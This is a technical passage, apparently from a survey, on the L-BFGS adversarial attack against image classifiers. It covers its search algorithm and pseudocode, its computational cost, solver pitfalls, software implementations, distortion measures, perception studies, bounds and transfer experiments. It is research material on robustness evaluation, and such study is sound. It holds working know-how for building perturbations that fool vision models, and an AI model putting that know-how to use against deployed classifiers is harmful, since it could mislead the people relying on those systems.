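The solver chooses which pixels to fix again in each iteration, so it can later free a pixel that reached its bound too early. In the second two-pixel example, the solver would hold the brighter pixel at white and continue with the other one. The background of an MNIST digit is black, so most pixels start at a bound. In the first iteration, the solver fixes any of these that a gradient step would push below black.

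Step 2 could take a lot of computation, because the path may bend once for every pixel. Byrd and colleagues found a way to update the calculation at each bend with a number of operations that depends on $m^2$ and not on $n$. To do this, they write the estimate in a compact form, $B = \theta I - WMW^T$, where $\theta$ is a single number, $I$ is the identity matrix, $W$ has $2m$ columns and $M$ is a small square matrix. L-BFGS-B therefore works from the same stored pairs but uses this form instead of the two loops, which multiply a vector by the inverse of $B$.

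### Searching for the constant

Every value of $C$ requires a complete run of the solver. Tabacof and Valle double $C$ until a run succeeds, then bisect between the last value that failed and the one that succeeded. Their algorithm is shown below with the settings from their experiments.

```
input: image x, target label l, small number ε

SOLVE(C, start): run L-BFGS-B from start to minimise
    ‖r‖ + C · loss(x + r, l)   with x + r in the box,
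    using 15 stored pairs and at most 150 iterations

r ← 0
C ← ε
repeat
    C ← 2C
    r ← SOLVE(C, r)
until the network gives x + r the label l

best ← r
C_low ← 0
C_high ← C
repeat
    C_mid ← (C_low + C_high) / 2
    r ← SOLVE(C_mid, r)
    if the network gives x + r the label l:
        best ← r
        C_high ← C_mid
    else:
        C_low ← C_mid
until C_high − C_low < ε

return best
```

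Each run starts from the previous solution, a technique called warm starting. Two neighbouring values of $C$ usually have similar solutions, so the later runs need fewer iterations. (Some authors, including Rauber and colleagues, call the search over the constant a line search. It is separate from the line search inside the solver.)

The table shows the algorithm's steps on the first two-pixel example, using the squared length and $\varepsilon = 0.025$. The attack succeeds when the score is at least zero.

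| Run | $C$ | Distance | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.081 | −0.60 | fails |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.143 | −0.29 | fails |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.231 | 0.15 | succeeds |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.143 | −0.29 | fails |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.191 | −0.04 | fails |
| 6 | 0.175 | 0.212 | 0.06 | succeeds |
| 7 | 0.1625 | 0.202 | 0.01 | succeeds |

After run 7, the critical constant must lie between 0.15 and 0.1625. The gap is smaller than $\varepsilon$, so the search stops and returns a perturbation 1% longer than the shortest one. With a smaller $\varepsilon$, the search would continue towards 0.16. Run 4 repeats run 2 because the bisection starts from zero rather than from the last constant that failed. Starting from 0.1 would have saved a run.

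### What the attack costs

The algorithm uses $\varepsilon$ as both the starting value for the doubling and the tolerance for the bisection. If the first success comes after $k$ doublings, the bisection starts with a gap of $2^k\varepsilon$ and takes $k + 1$ halvings to bring it below $\varepsilon$. The search therefore takes $2k + 1$ runs of the solver. In the example $k$ is 3, which gives the seven runs in the table.

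With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, a common default in later software, finding a critical constant of 0.16 takes 14 doublings and 29 runs in total. If every run uses all 150 iterations, the attack on one image needs 4,350 iterations. Each iteration requires at least one forward and one backward pass, plus at least one more forward pass each time the line search shortens the step. At this rate, the 125 adversarial photographs in Tabacof and Valle's OverFeat experiment would need up to about 540,000 iterations, though warm starting usually reduces the total.

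Much of this effort goes into unnecessary precision. In the two-pixel example, a constant 1.6% too high made the perturbation only 1% too long, whereas a tolerance of $10^{-5}$ fixes the constant to within 0.01%. Bisecting until the gap is below 1% of $C$ would take 21 runs instead of 29. With a fixed tolerance, the number of runs and the relative precision also vary between images. A critical constant of 32 would take 45 runs, while one of $10^{-5}$ would take only three and give a much cruder result.

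The passes also have to run one after another because each step depends on the gradient from the last. Graphics processors are fastest when they handle many images at once, but in this attack each image needs its own constant, stored pairs and line search, so the usual software attacks images one by one. It also calls a general-purpose solver outside the deep-learning framework. Tabacof and Valle called a Fortran library from Torch7, and their code notes say it was as fast as Torch7's own L-BFGS, which did not support bounds.

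Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2022) write in *LP-BFGS Attack* that researchers gradually shelved attacks based on the Hessian, or on approximations to it, because these attacks took so much computation and memory. For L-BFGS, only the computation is a convincing reason, since 35 megabytes was not much memory even in 2013. The LP-BFGS attack changes only a limited number of pixels, which makes the Hessian small. For example, 100 pixels would give it 10,000 entries.

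### How the solver can miss the shortest perturbation

L-BFGS-B normally stops when the projected gradient, which excludes movement past a bound, is close to zero. It also stops at the iteration limit, whether or not it has found a minimum. Byrd and colleagues tested it on 18 problems with up to 2,000 variables, and six needed more than 150 iterations. One of these, with only 133 variables, took 266 iterations, while LANCELOT, a competing solver, needed 27 with exact second derivatives. The problems were not neural networks, and the tests used only four stored pairs, but the results make it doubtful that 150 iterations are always enough for 146,523 pixels. A run that stops early may fail at a constant that would have worked, and the bisection then moves on to larger constants and longer perturbations.

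A small gradient can also make the solver stop too early. If the loss is almost flat at the original image, the solver may stop immediately and report a failure, as it did against the defence called defensive distillation.

Even when the solver reaches a minimum, it may be only a local one. The line search accepts only steps that lower $F$, so L-BFGS-B cannot leave a shallow minimum for a deeper one. It also cannot represent negative curvature. When the slope falls along a step, $s^T y$ is negative, and Byrd and colleagues discard the pair to keep $B$ positive definite. Such steps can be common on a deep network, and the solver then works with older information about the curvature.

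Local minima also undermine the bisection, which assumes that runs fail below a single critical constant and succeed above it. For a deep network, the outcome of a run can depend on where it starts. A run at $C = 0.1$ may fail from the original image but succeed from a nearby adversarial example, so warm starting can change the result as well as speed up the search. The algorithm also returns the most recent success, even if an earlier run found a shorter perturbation. An implementation can easily correct this by keeping the shortest successful perturbation. Trying several starting points would help too, but it would multiply the computation.

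To guard against such failures, Rauber and colleagues recommend running as many attacks as possible on each image and keeping the smallest perturbation found.

### Software versions

Implementations of the attack differ enough to give different distortions for the same network. Rauber and colleagues' Foolbox paper describes a version that minimises the loss plus $\lambda\|r\|_2^2$ and searches over $\lambda$, which plays the role of $c$. If the user gives no target, Foolbox first runs a simple gradient attack, which moves the image along the gradient of the correct label's loss until the network's label changes. L-BFGS then targets the new label. This is sensible because a label the gradient attack reaches is likely to be close to the original image.

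Foolbox's documentation for version 1.8.0, *Gradient-based attacks*, gives a different rule, which picks the target at random from all the wrong labels. But the default number of random targets there is zero, so the code may still have followed the paper. A random label among ImageNet's 1,000 will usually be much harder to reach than the nearest one, so anyone comparing results should set the target explicitly. The page describes the attack as a generalisation of Tabacof and Valle's algorithm, with $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ and 150 iterations. The default distance is the mean squared change per pixel value, which equals the squared length divided by $n$.

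Foolbox also had a version of the attack for models whose gradients were unavailable. It estimated each gradient by changing one pixel value at a time, which took at least 785 forward passes for an MNIST digit and 146,524 for an OverFeat photograph. Rauber and colleagues recommended it only for small inputs.

MindArmour, a security toolbox for Huawei's MindSpore framework, also cites Tabacof and Valle and uses their 15 pairs and 150 iterations. But MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.lbfgs* (2019) leaves out the bisection. It doubles $C$ up to 30 times, starts every run from the original image and returns the first success. In the two-pixel example, it would stop at run 3 with a perturbation 15% too long.

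More seriously, the same code gives the solver the wrong gradient. The function being minimized, $F$, is the distance plus $C$ times the cross-entropy, but the code supplies the gradient of the cross-entropy alone, without the factor $C$. The search direction therefore doesn't account for how far the image has moved. When $C$ is small, $F$ can rise in a direction where the supplied gradient implies it should fall, causing the line search to fail. The code may still find adversarial examples, but their distance from the original image is poor evidence of how close the nearest one is.

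By version 2.3.0, Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks* no longer listed the L-BFGS attack, although it still listed Carlini and Wagner's. The solver itself is still available. R's source code includes a C translation of the Fortran routines as of version 4.6.0, and Python users can call L-BFGS-B through SciPy, as MindArmour does. Someone who wants to run the attack in 2026 can install an old release of Foolbox or write the two loops of the outer search around one of these implementations.

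## Distortion measures and the bounds they give

Papers usually summarise an attack on a whole dataset with one number, the average size of the successful perturbations. Szegedy and colleagues measure size by the root-mean-square (RMS) distortion,

$$\text{RMS}(r) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^2} = \frac{\|r\|_2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of pixel values. For one small network on MNIST, where $n$ is 784, they give an average of 0.063, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Multiplying by $\sqrt{784} = 28$ turns this into an L2 distance of about 1.76, and multiplying by 255 turns it into about 16 grey levels. For AlexNet, an early deep network for ImageNet photographs, the average is 0.006508, or about 1.7 levels. (The captions call the measure a standard deviation, which is the same thing only if the changes average out to zero.)

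An RMS distortion of 16 levels can come from changing every pixel by 16 levels or from changing a few pixels by much more. Two other measures distinguish these cases. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any pixel, and the L0 distance is the number of pixels changed. The table gives three constructed perturbations of an MNIST digit.

| Perturbation | L2 | RMS | L∞ | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
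| Every pixel changes by 0.063 | 1.76 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 784 |
| 100 pixels change by 0.176 | 1.76 | 0.063 | 0.176 | 100 |
| Three pixels go from black to white | 1.73 | 0.062 | 1 | 3 |

The L∞ distance is at least the RMS distortion and at most the L2 distance. For a digit with an RMS distortion of 0.063, it can therefore be anything from 0.063 to 1, the maximum the box constraint allows. Because the L-BFGS attack minimises the L2 distance, its results are weak evidence of how a network would fare against an attack that limits the L∞ distance.

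### Comparing figures from different papers

A difference in image size is enough to make RMS distortion and L2 distance rank perturbations in opposite orders. The AlexNet perturbations have about a tenth of the RMS distortion of the MNIST ones. But a 224 × 224 color photograph has 150,528 values, so AlexNet's RMS distortion of 0.006508 corresponds to an L2 distance of about 2.5, which is 43% more than the 1.76 for MNIST.

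Neither L2 distance nor RMS distortion removes the effect of image size. Enlarging an image and its perturbation by replacing each pixel with four identical ones doubles the L2 distance and quadruples the L0 distance, but leaves the RMS and L∞ distances unchanged. Even with RMS distortion, small changes add up over more pixels in a large photograph, so a low value there can reflect the size of the image as well as a weakness of the network.

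Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who introduced the later DeepFool attack, used a relative measure, $\|r\|_2/\|x\|_2$, averaged over the images. Dividing by the length of the image corrects for the number of pixels but makes the measure depend on brightness. A digit drawn with 100 white pixels on black has a length of 10, so a perturbation of length 1.76 has a relative size of 0.176. The same digit in black on white has a length of about 26.2, so the same perturbation has a relative size of 0.067.

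The pixel scale matters too, since an L2 distance of 1.76 becomes about 450 if pixels run from 0 to 255. Szegedy and colleagues mix up their units in one experiment on transfer. They enlarge the perturbations to an RMS distortion of 0.1, but their formula divides $r$ by its L2 length and multiplies by 0.1. Taken literally, this would shrink the RMS distortion to 0.0036, so the formula needs another factor of 28.

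### What people notice

Researchers want perturbations to be small mainly so that people will not notice them or will still see the same object. Szegedy and colleagues call their perturbations hardly perceptible, but support this with sample pictures rather than a test on viewers.

If people judged images by a pixel norm, all the just-noticeable changes to one photograph would have the same norm. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* with three photographs and ten patterns of change. Participants increased each change step by step until they could just see a difference from the original. Of the 68 people who enrolled, 42 passed the attention checks.

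For a photograph of a macaw, the median L2 distance (with pixels from 0 to 255) was 1,049 for a pattern from a gradient attack, but 4,402 when every value moved towards mid-grey by the same amount. In a photograph of a cat, participants noticed a change to 288 red values at a median of 62 levels when the values were scattered at random, but at 37 when they were around the eyes. Every norm of the form $(\sum |r_i|^p)^{1/p}$ depends only on the sizes of the changes, not their positions, so none can account for the difference in the cat photograph. The norm with $p = 3$ came closest to the participants' judgements.

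The macaw result also gives a rough check on the AlexNet perturbations. The photographs had 268,203 values, so a distance of 1,049 is an RMS distortion of about 2.0 levels, slightly more than AlexNet's average of 1.7. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people photographs of birds with L∞ changes of up to 1, 2, 4 or 8 levels. They mostly missed the two smaller changes, usually noticed the 4-level change, and noticed the 8-level change more than 80% of the time. Both studies used different attacks and pictures from the AlexNet experiment, but they make it plausible that AlexNet's perturbations were "hardly perceptible".

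For MNIST, the distances between real digits are a better yardstick. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, reports a 7 and a 9 that are 3.21 apart in L2 distance. Any classifier that labels both correctly must switch labels somewhere on the line between them, so at least one of the two digits is within 1.61 of an image with another label. An L2 distance of 1.76 is therefore not tiny on MNIST. Goodfellow prefers L∞ distance because two digits of different classes can be closer in L2 distance than a digit and a noisy copy of it.

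In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue that a small distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. A small distance isn't necessary because a slight rotation or shift can change nearly every pixel while leaving a picture looking almost the same. In two such examples, 32 × 32-pixel colour images were at least 15.8 from their originals in L2 distance, where the maximum possible is 55.4.

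To test sufficiency, they asked 399 people to name the digit or object in small images. Some participants saw unaltered images, and others saw images altered to fool a network. A third group saw images about as close to the originals as those, but designed to mislead people as well. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

| Distance from original | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
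|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4–5% of pixels (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

These limits are generous, since CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values and an L2 distance of 6 is therefore an RMS distortion of 0.108, about 17 times the average for the AlexNet examples. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people within lower limits. Their result is a strong objection to assuming that any fixed distance guarantees similarity, but it does not show that the original AlexNet examples looked different to people.

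Visibility also varies between attacks with the same distance limit. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten participants each saw 40 images from four attacks, all with an L∞ limit of 16 levels, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack but about 30% from each of two others. Because all 40 images were altered and participants had to choose exactly half, these figures rank the attacks by visibility but do not measure how often people would notice the changes in ordinary use.

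LPIPS, a learned alternative to pixel distances, compares the activations two images produce inside a trained network. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports a correlation of 0.94 between people's judgements of adversarial images and LPIPS based on AlexNet. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), adversarial changes of up to 8 levels had an average LPIPS distance of 0.067, close to the 0.074 for cropping an image by two pixels and resizing it, but the paper does not claim that the changes are invisible. *RAID* (2025), a dataset of attacks on detectors of AI-generated images, also does not claim that its perturbations are invisible, and treats a low LPIPS value only as evidence of low measured distortion.

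Automated measures can also be badly wrong about other kinds of change. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) asked 346 people to rate images from six attacks that recolour or regenerate a picture without any pixel limit. The participants could tell the altered images from real ones for all six. A combined score from eight automated measures put the attacks in nearly the reverse of the participants' order, with the most conspicuous one first. However, most of these measures compare whole collections of images, so they are poorly suited to measuring the distance between an image and its altered copy.

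### Why a found distortion is an upper bound

Under any distortion measure, a successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists at the distance it found. A closer one may exist, so this distance is an upper bound on the minimum, both for the target label and for an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label. If the attack fails, it provides no bound on either minimum.

A weak attack therefore makes a network look more robust than it is. Suppose the nearest adversarial examples for networks A and B are at distances of 1.0 and 1.5. If an attack finds examples at 2.0 for A and 1.6 for B, both results are valid upper bounds, but A looks more robust even though B is. Averaging over many images does not correct this error, because the attack never underestimates the distance.

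The MNIST experiments show that the reported average distortions were sufficient to bring accuracy down to 0%. Szegedy and colleagues describe these figures as the average minimum distortion "necessary" to do so, but to show that, they would have needed a proof that no smaller perturbation works.

### A lower bound from the layers

The same paper takes a step towards such a proof by bounding how much a network can amplify a perturbation. A function $\phi$ has the Lipschitz constant $L$ if

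$$\|\phi(x+r) - \phi(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|r\|_2$$

for every $x$ and $r$. A typical layer computes $\max(0, Wx + b)$, with weights $W$ and constants $b$. The bound for a whole network follows in three steps.

1. The constants $b$ cancel when one output is subtracted from the other, so before the maximum the two outputs differ by $Wr$. The length of $Wr$ is at most $\|W\|\,\|r\|_2$, where $\|W\|$ is the largest singular value of $W$, the most by which it can stretch any vector.
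2. Replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two numbers further apart. The Lipschitz constant of the layer is therefore at most $\|W\|$.
3. Each layer multiplies the length of the difference by at most its own constant, so the constant of the whole network is at most the product of the layers' constants.

In a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, $W$ is too large to handle directly. The paper uses the Fourier transform to split it into many small matrices, one for each spatial frequency, and takes the largest norm among them. For AlexNet, this gives the following bounds.

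| Layer | Bound | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolution 3 | 7 | 192.5 |
| Convolution 4 | 7.5 | 1,444 |
| Convolution 5 | 11 | 15,881 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 | 49,550 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 | 198,198 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 | 792,792 |

The product, about $7.9 \times 10^5$, can be turned into a radius within which the label cannot change. Suppose the largest logit exceeds every other logit by at least $g$. To change the label, a perturbation has to close one of these gaps. If the vector of logits moves by a distance $\delta$, the difference between two logits changes by at most $\sqrt{2}\,\delta$, and $\delta$ is at most $L\|r\|_2$. The label therefore cannot change as long as

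$$\|r\|_2 < \frac{g}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

With a gap of 10, the winning label is at least 22,000 times as probable as any other, but the guaranteed radius is only $10/(1.414 \times 792{,}792) \approx 9 \times 10^{-6}$. Changing one colour value by a single level out of 255 moves the image by 0.0039, about 440 times as far, so the guarantee covers no other image with whole-number levels.

For a photograph with this gap and AlexNet's average distortion, the distance to the nearest adversarial example would be between 0.000009, the bound from the theory, and 2.5, the bound from the attack. These differ by a factor of about 280,000. The lower bound is also slightly too high, partly because the table leaves out AlexNet's normalisation layers, which have constants of their own. The paper also assumes that max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, never increases a distance. This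 is true for separate windows, but AlexNet's windows overlap, so one value can appear in up to four outputs and a pooling layer can double the length of a change.

The bound is so loose because it assumes that every layer stretches the perturbation by the maximum amount. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every positive input unchanged and their true constant is 1. The bound also has to hold for all possible inputs, while the robustness of one photograph depends only on how the network behaves near that photograph.

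Szegedy and colleagues say that large bounds do not prove that adversarial examples exist, but that small bounds guarantee there are none. They suggest penalising the bounds during training. But a small $L$ rules out adversarial examples only if the logit gap is large enough. Dividing the last layer's weights and biases by ten makes both $L$ and every logit gap ten times smaller, so the guaranteed radius and the labels stay the same.

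### Computing the true minimum

For very small networks, a program can find the nearest adversarial example almost exactly. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) does this with Reluplex, a program that proves properties of networks whose layers take the form $\max(0, Wx + b)$. Given an image, a target label and a radius, Reluplex either proves that the network assigns that label to no image within the radius or returns an image that gets it.

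The search starts with a lower bound of zero and an upper bound equal to the distance of an adversarial example found by Carlini and Wagner's attack. Reluplex tests a radius between the two, and the result either raises the lower bound or reduces the upper one. The search stops when the bounds are less than 0.001 apart. Reluplex originally supported only the L∞ distance, but the team added the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes, by rewriting $|x|$ as $\max(0, 2x) - x$.

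The team's MNIST network had three layers of 24 neurons and an accuracy of 97%. They tried all nine wrong labels for each of ten digits, which made 90 searches per network and distance. With the L∞ distance, 38 searches finished before the time limit. Across these, the attack's distance averaged 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038, and the average improvement per search was about 12%. On a second network, trained on adversarial examples, 81 searches finished and the improvement was again about 12%. With the L1 distance, the improvement on this network was about 6%.

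Individual results could be much worse. For one digit, the nearest adversarial examples were 21% to 47% closer than those the attack had found. Gradient descent first moved away from the nearest example and ended in a local minimum. Starting with a small step towards the known solution fixed the problem, but random starting points helped little.

These results suggest that a good optimisation-based attack is fairly reliable on average, at least on a tiny network. They do not directly measure the error of the L-BFGS attack, because the experiment used a different attack and did not include the L2 distance. The searches that finished on the ordinary network were also probably the easier ones, since the attack's average distance was 0.042 for these but 0.063 for all 90.

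Exact minima can also be used to test a defence without depending on the strength of an attack. In the 35 searches that finished on both networks with the L∞ distance, training on adversarial examples raised the average minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The defence therefore moved the adversarial examples further away and didn't just make them harder for one attack to find. In seven of the 35 cases, however, the nearest adversarial example was closer after training, by 13% on average.

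The drawback is computing time, which rises steeply in the worst case with every known method because the verification problem is NP-complete. Carlini and colleagues put the practical limit at a few hundred neurons. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* credits Tjeng and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues with faster methods. Other researchers have handled larger networks by proving only a lower bound instead of finding the exact minimum. Randomised smoothing, for example, labels an image by a majority vote over many noisy copies. It works for ImageNet photographs and gives an L2 radius that holds with high probability, but the guarantee applies to the vote and not to the original network's answer.

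In 2025, Fazlija and colleagues listed certification among the established defences against attacks that limit pixel changes. But a certificate covers only changes within its stated distance. The most conspicuous recolouring attack in their study fooled a network trained on adversarial examples for 92% of the images. A certificate for small L2 changes would have ruled out an error only if the recoloured image lay within the certified radius.

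## Experiments on undefended networks

Szegedy and colleagues attacked six small MNIST models, the photograph classifier AlexNet, and a large network trained on images from YouTube. None of them had any defence. They report finding a very close adversarial example for every image they tried, but they give much detail only for the MNIST results.

### Six models for handwritten digits

Three of the MNIST models are linear classifiers, which apply the softmax function directly to weighted sums of the pixels. They differ only in the strength $\lambda$ of their weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. Two more have two hidden layers of sigmoid units, with 100 units per layer in one model and 200 in the other. The sixth puts a softmax classifier on top of an autoencoder, which learns 400 features by reconstructing its input. The team trained all six with L-BFGS, the same kind of solver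 they used for the attack.

| Model | Training error | Test error | Average RMS distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, $\lambda = 10^{-2}$ | 10% | 9.4% | 0.1 |
| Linear, $\lambda = 1$ | 21.2% | 20% | 0.14 |
| Sigmoid, 100-100-10 | 0% | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Sigmoid, 200-200-10 | 0% | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder, 400-10 | 0.57% | 1.9% | 0.086 |

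At these distortions, every model's accuracy on the training images fell to 0%. The team also tested Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel by an independent random amount, with a standard deviation of 1. The digits became hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. Noise this strong pushes many pixels outside their valid range, but even after clipping, the RMS change to a black pixel would be about 0.51, roughly eight times the distortion of the adversarial examples.

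The linear classifier with the strongest weight decay looks the most robust, but it misclassifies a fifth of the images before any attack. Its average perturbation has an L2 length of 3.9, more than the 3.21 that Goodfellow measured between the real 7 and 9, so the change is not small. The average is also ambiguous because Szegedy and colleagues do not say whether they included images that the model already got wrong, which need no perturbation. If they counted these as zeros, the other images needed an average distortion of 0.18 (root mean square per pixel).

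The target labels pose a similar problem, because the team gives no rule for choosing them on MNIST, and any wrong label for each image is enough to produce an accuracy of 0%. Aiming at the nearest wrong label would give smaller distortions than aiming at a random one. The team also did not check whether a shorter perturbation existed, so the average distortions are upper bounds on the minimum needed.

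The experiments also covered only fully connected models, in which every unit receives input from the whole preceding layer. Szegedy and colleagues had no results yet for convolutional networks on MNIST, although Tabacof and Valle mistakenly credit them with some. Later work partly filled this gap. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, report an average distortion of 0.095 for a convolutional network, with an error rate of 100%. Tabacof and Valle report a standard deviation of 23.0 grey levels, or 0.090, for their convolutional network. These figures agree well, although Gu and Rigazio used one constant for the whole dataset instead of searching for the best one for each image.

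### AlexNet and the car detector

AlexNet's average distortion, about 1.7 grey levels, was measured on 64 photographs. AlexNet labelled every adversarial example in the published pictures "ostrich", and Szegedy and colleagues had to magnify the differences from the originals ten times for printing. They stress that they chose the examples at random and did not select among the results, which makes the pictures more convincing.

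They do not report how much the distortion varied between photographs, but Tabacof and Valle's results suggest that it may have varied a lot. Their 125 perturbations for OverFeat, a network of similar design, had an average standard deviation of 1.9 levels, with a spread of 2.0. The average is close to AlexNet's, so the small distortions on photographs were not limited to one network or one team.

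(Tabacof and Valle's table also lists a mean change of 118.4 levels for OverFeat, which cannot be right for pictures that look unchanged. It is close to the average brightness of photographs, so they probably added this average when they converted the perturbations back to grey levels.)

The third network, QuocNet, had about a billion parameters and was trained on roughly ten million unlabelled YouTube images. Szegedy's team trained a classifier on its last layer to decide whether a picture showed a car. After the attack, the classifier no longer recognised the cars in the published examples. With only two labels, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same. The team reports neither the average distortion nor the number of pictures, so the experiment shows that the attack can work on such a network but provides little evidence of how robust the network is.

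### Transfer between models

Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer by making adversarial examples for each MNIST model and testing them on the other five. The table shows the error rates in per cent. Each row represents a source of images, with its distortion in brackets, and each column represents a model that classified them.

| Source of images | Linear, $10^{-4}$ | Linear, $10^{-2}$ | Linear, $1$ | 100-100-10 | 200-200-10 | Autoencoder |
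|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered training images | 6.7 | 10 | 21.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Linear, $10^{-4}$ (0.062) | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Linear, $10^{-2}$ (0.1) | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 |
| Linear, $1$ (0.14) | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 |
| 100-100-10 (0.058) | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 |
| 200-200-10 (0.065) | 38.2 | 14 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 |
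| Autoencoder (0.086) | 23.4 | 16 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 |
| Gaussian noise (0.1) | 5.0 | 10.1 | 18.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Gaussian noise (0.3) | 15.6 | 11.3 | 22.7 | 5 | 4.3 | 3.1 |

The models misclassify 2% to 87.1% of the adversarial examples generated for other models, but some of these errors are not due to transfer. The linear model with $\lambda = 1$ misclassifies 21.2% of unaltered images, and adversarial examples generated for four of the five other models raise its error rate by less than four percentage points or not at all.

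Such small differences may also be due to chance. Nearly all the percentages in the table are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that the team used about 256 images. A measured rate of 20% would then have a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Sampling error of this size would also explain why the error rate of the same linear model seems to fall to 18.3% when noise is added.

The highest rates come from the two linear models with the largest perturbations. Without those two models' examples, the sigmoid networks and the autoencoder misclassify only 2% to 20.3% of the other models' examples. The direction of a perturbation also matters across models, not just its size. At a distortion of 0.1, examples made for a linear model fooled the sigmoid networks 35.9% and 27.3% of the time, while noise of the same size fooled neither.

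These percentages count any wrong label as a success, so they give no evidence that an attacker could use one of these models to make another produce a *chosen* label.

### Transfer between training sets

All six models learned from the same images, which might explain why they shared errors. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and one on the second, then attacked all three on test images. They also repeated the transfer test with each perturbation enlarged to an RMS distortion of 0.1. The table gives error rates in per cent.

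| Source of images | 100-100-10, first half | 123-456-10, first half | 100-100-10, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered test images | 2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 100-100-10, first half (0.062) | 100 | 26.2 | 5.9 |
| 123-456-10, first half (0.059) | 6.25 | 100 | 5.1 |
| 100-100-10, second half (0.058) | 8.2 | 8.2 | 100 |
| Gaussian noise (0.06) | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 100-100-10, first half (enlarged to 0.1) | 100 | 98 | 43 |
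| 123-456-10, first half (enlarged to 0.1) | 96 | 100 | 22 |
| 100-100-10, second half (enlarged to 0.1) | 27 | 50 | 100 |
| Gaussian noise (0.1) | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

The original perturbations made for one network produced error rates of 5.1% to 8.2% on a network trained on the other half of the data, only three to six percentage points above the rate for unaltered images. Enlarging the perturbations raised the error rates to between 22% and 50%, while noise of the same size had almost no effect. The results with enlarged perturbations are much better evidence that the weakness does not depend on a particular set of training images.

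The team reports enlarging the perturbations by 40% on average, but going from 0.06 to 0.1 is an increase of about 67%. The 40% figure may come from the reverse comparison, since 0.06 is 40% less than 0.1. Enlarging a perturbation can also push pixels outside the allowed range, and the team does not mention clipping them, so some of the enlarged examples may not have been valid images.

The steep rise makes sense because the attack looks for the shortest perturbation, which ends just past the boundary of the network under attack. Suppose that two linear classifiers have boundaries at the same distance $d$ from an image, and that $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. Moving a distance $t$ straight towards the first boundary brings the image only $\rho t$ closer to the second, so both classifiers change their label only if

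$$t \ge \frac{d}{\rho}$$

At $t = d$, this requires $\rho = 1$, so the two boundaries must be identical, but at $t = 1.67d$ a cosine of 0.6 is enough. Another network may therefore still be fooled by slightly longer perturbations even if the shortest ones rarely transfer to it.

### Pockets in the space of images

Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely find. They also compare them to the rational numbers. If this meant that adversarial examples were isolated points scattered everywhere, a rounding error or a little camera noise might be enough to make one harmless.

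The comparison is not correct in the strict mathematical sense. The logits are continuous, so if one is strictly the largest at some image, it is also the largest at every image within some distance. Every such adversarial example is therefore surrounded by others, and every correctly classified image has a neighbourhood that contains none. But continuity does not guarantee that these neighbourhoods are large enough to matter. The radius calculated above for AlexNet was smaller than one grey level.

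Tabacof and Valle tested the size of the regions by adding noise. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three models: a linear classifier and a convolutional network on MNIST, and OverFeat on ImageNet. For the MNIST images, they chose target labels at random. For OverFeat, they took five photographs from each of five classes and paired each photograph with five target labels.

They then added Gaussian noise to every adversarial image and its original. The noise had the same mean as the values in the perturbation, and its variance ranged from $2^{-5}$ to $2^5$ times theirs (0.18 to 5.7 times their standard deviation). At each noise level, they classified 100 noisy copies of each image and counted how many kept their label.

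Most adversarial images did not return to the correct label after a little noise. Moving them completely out of the adversarial region required noise with a much higher variance than the perturbation, especially for OverFeat. The original images were much more stable than the adversarial ones. Results varied widely between images, and some adversarial labels disappeared at low noise while others survived every level. Gu and Rigazio also concluded from noise tests that these regions were "relatively large", having first assumed that they were small and localised.

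### What random noise can measure

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such tests are limited because zero-mean noise has an average effect of zero along any given direction. This makes noise a very inefficient way to explore the one direction that leads to the boundary.

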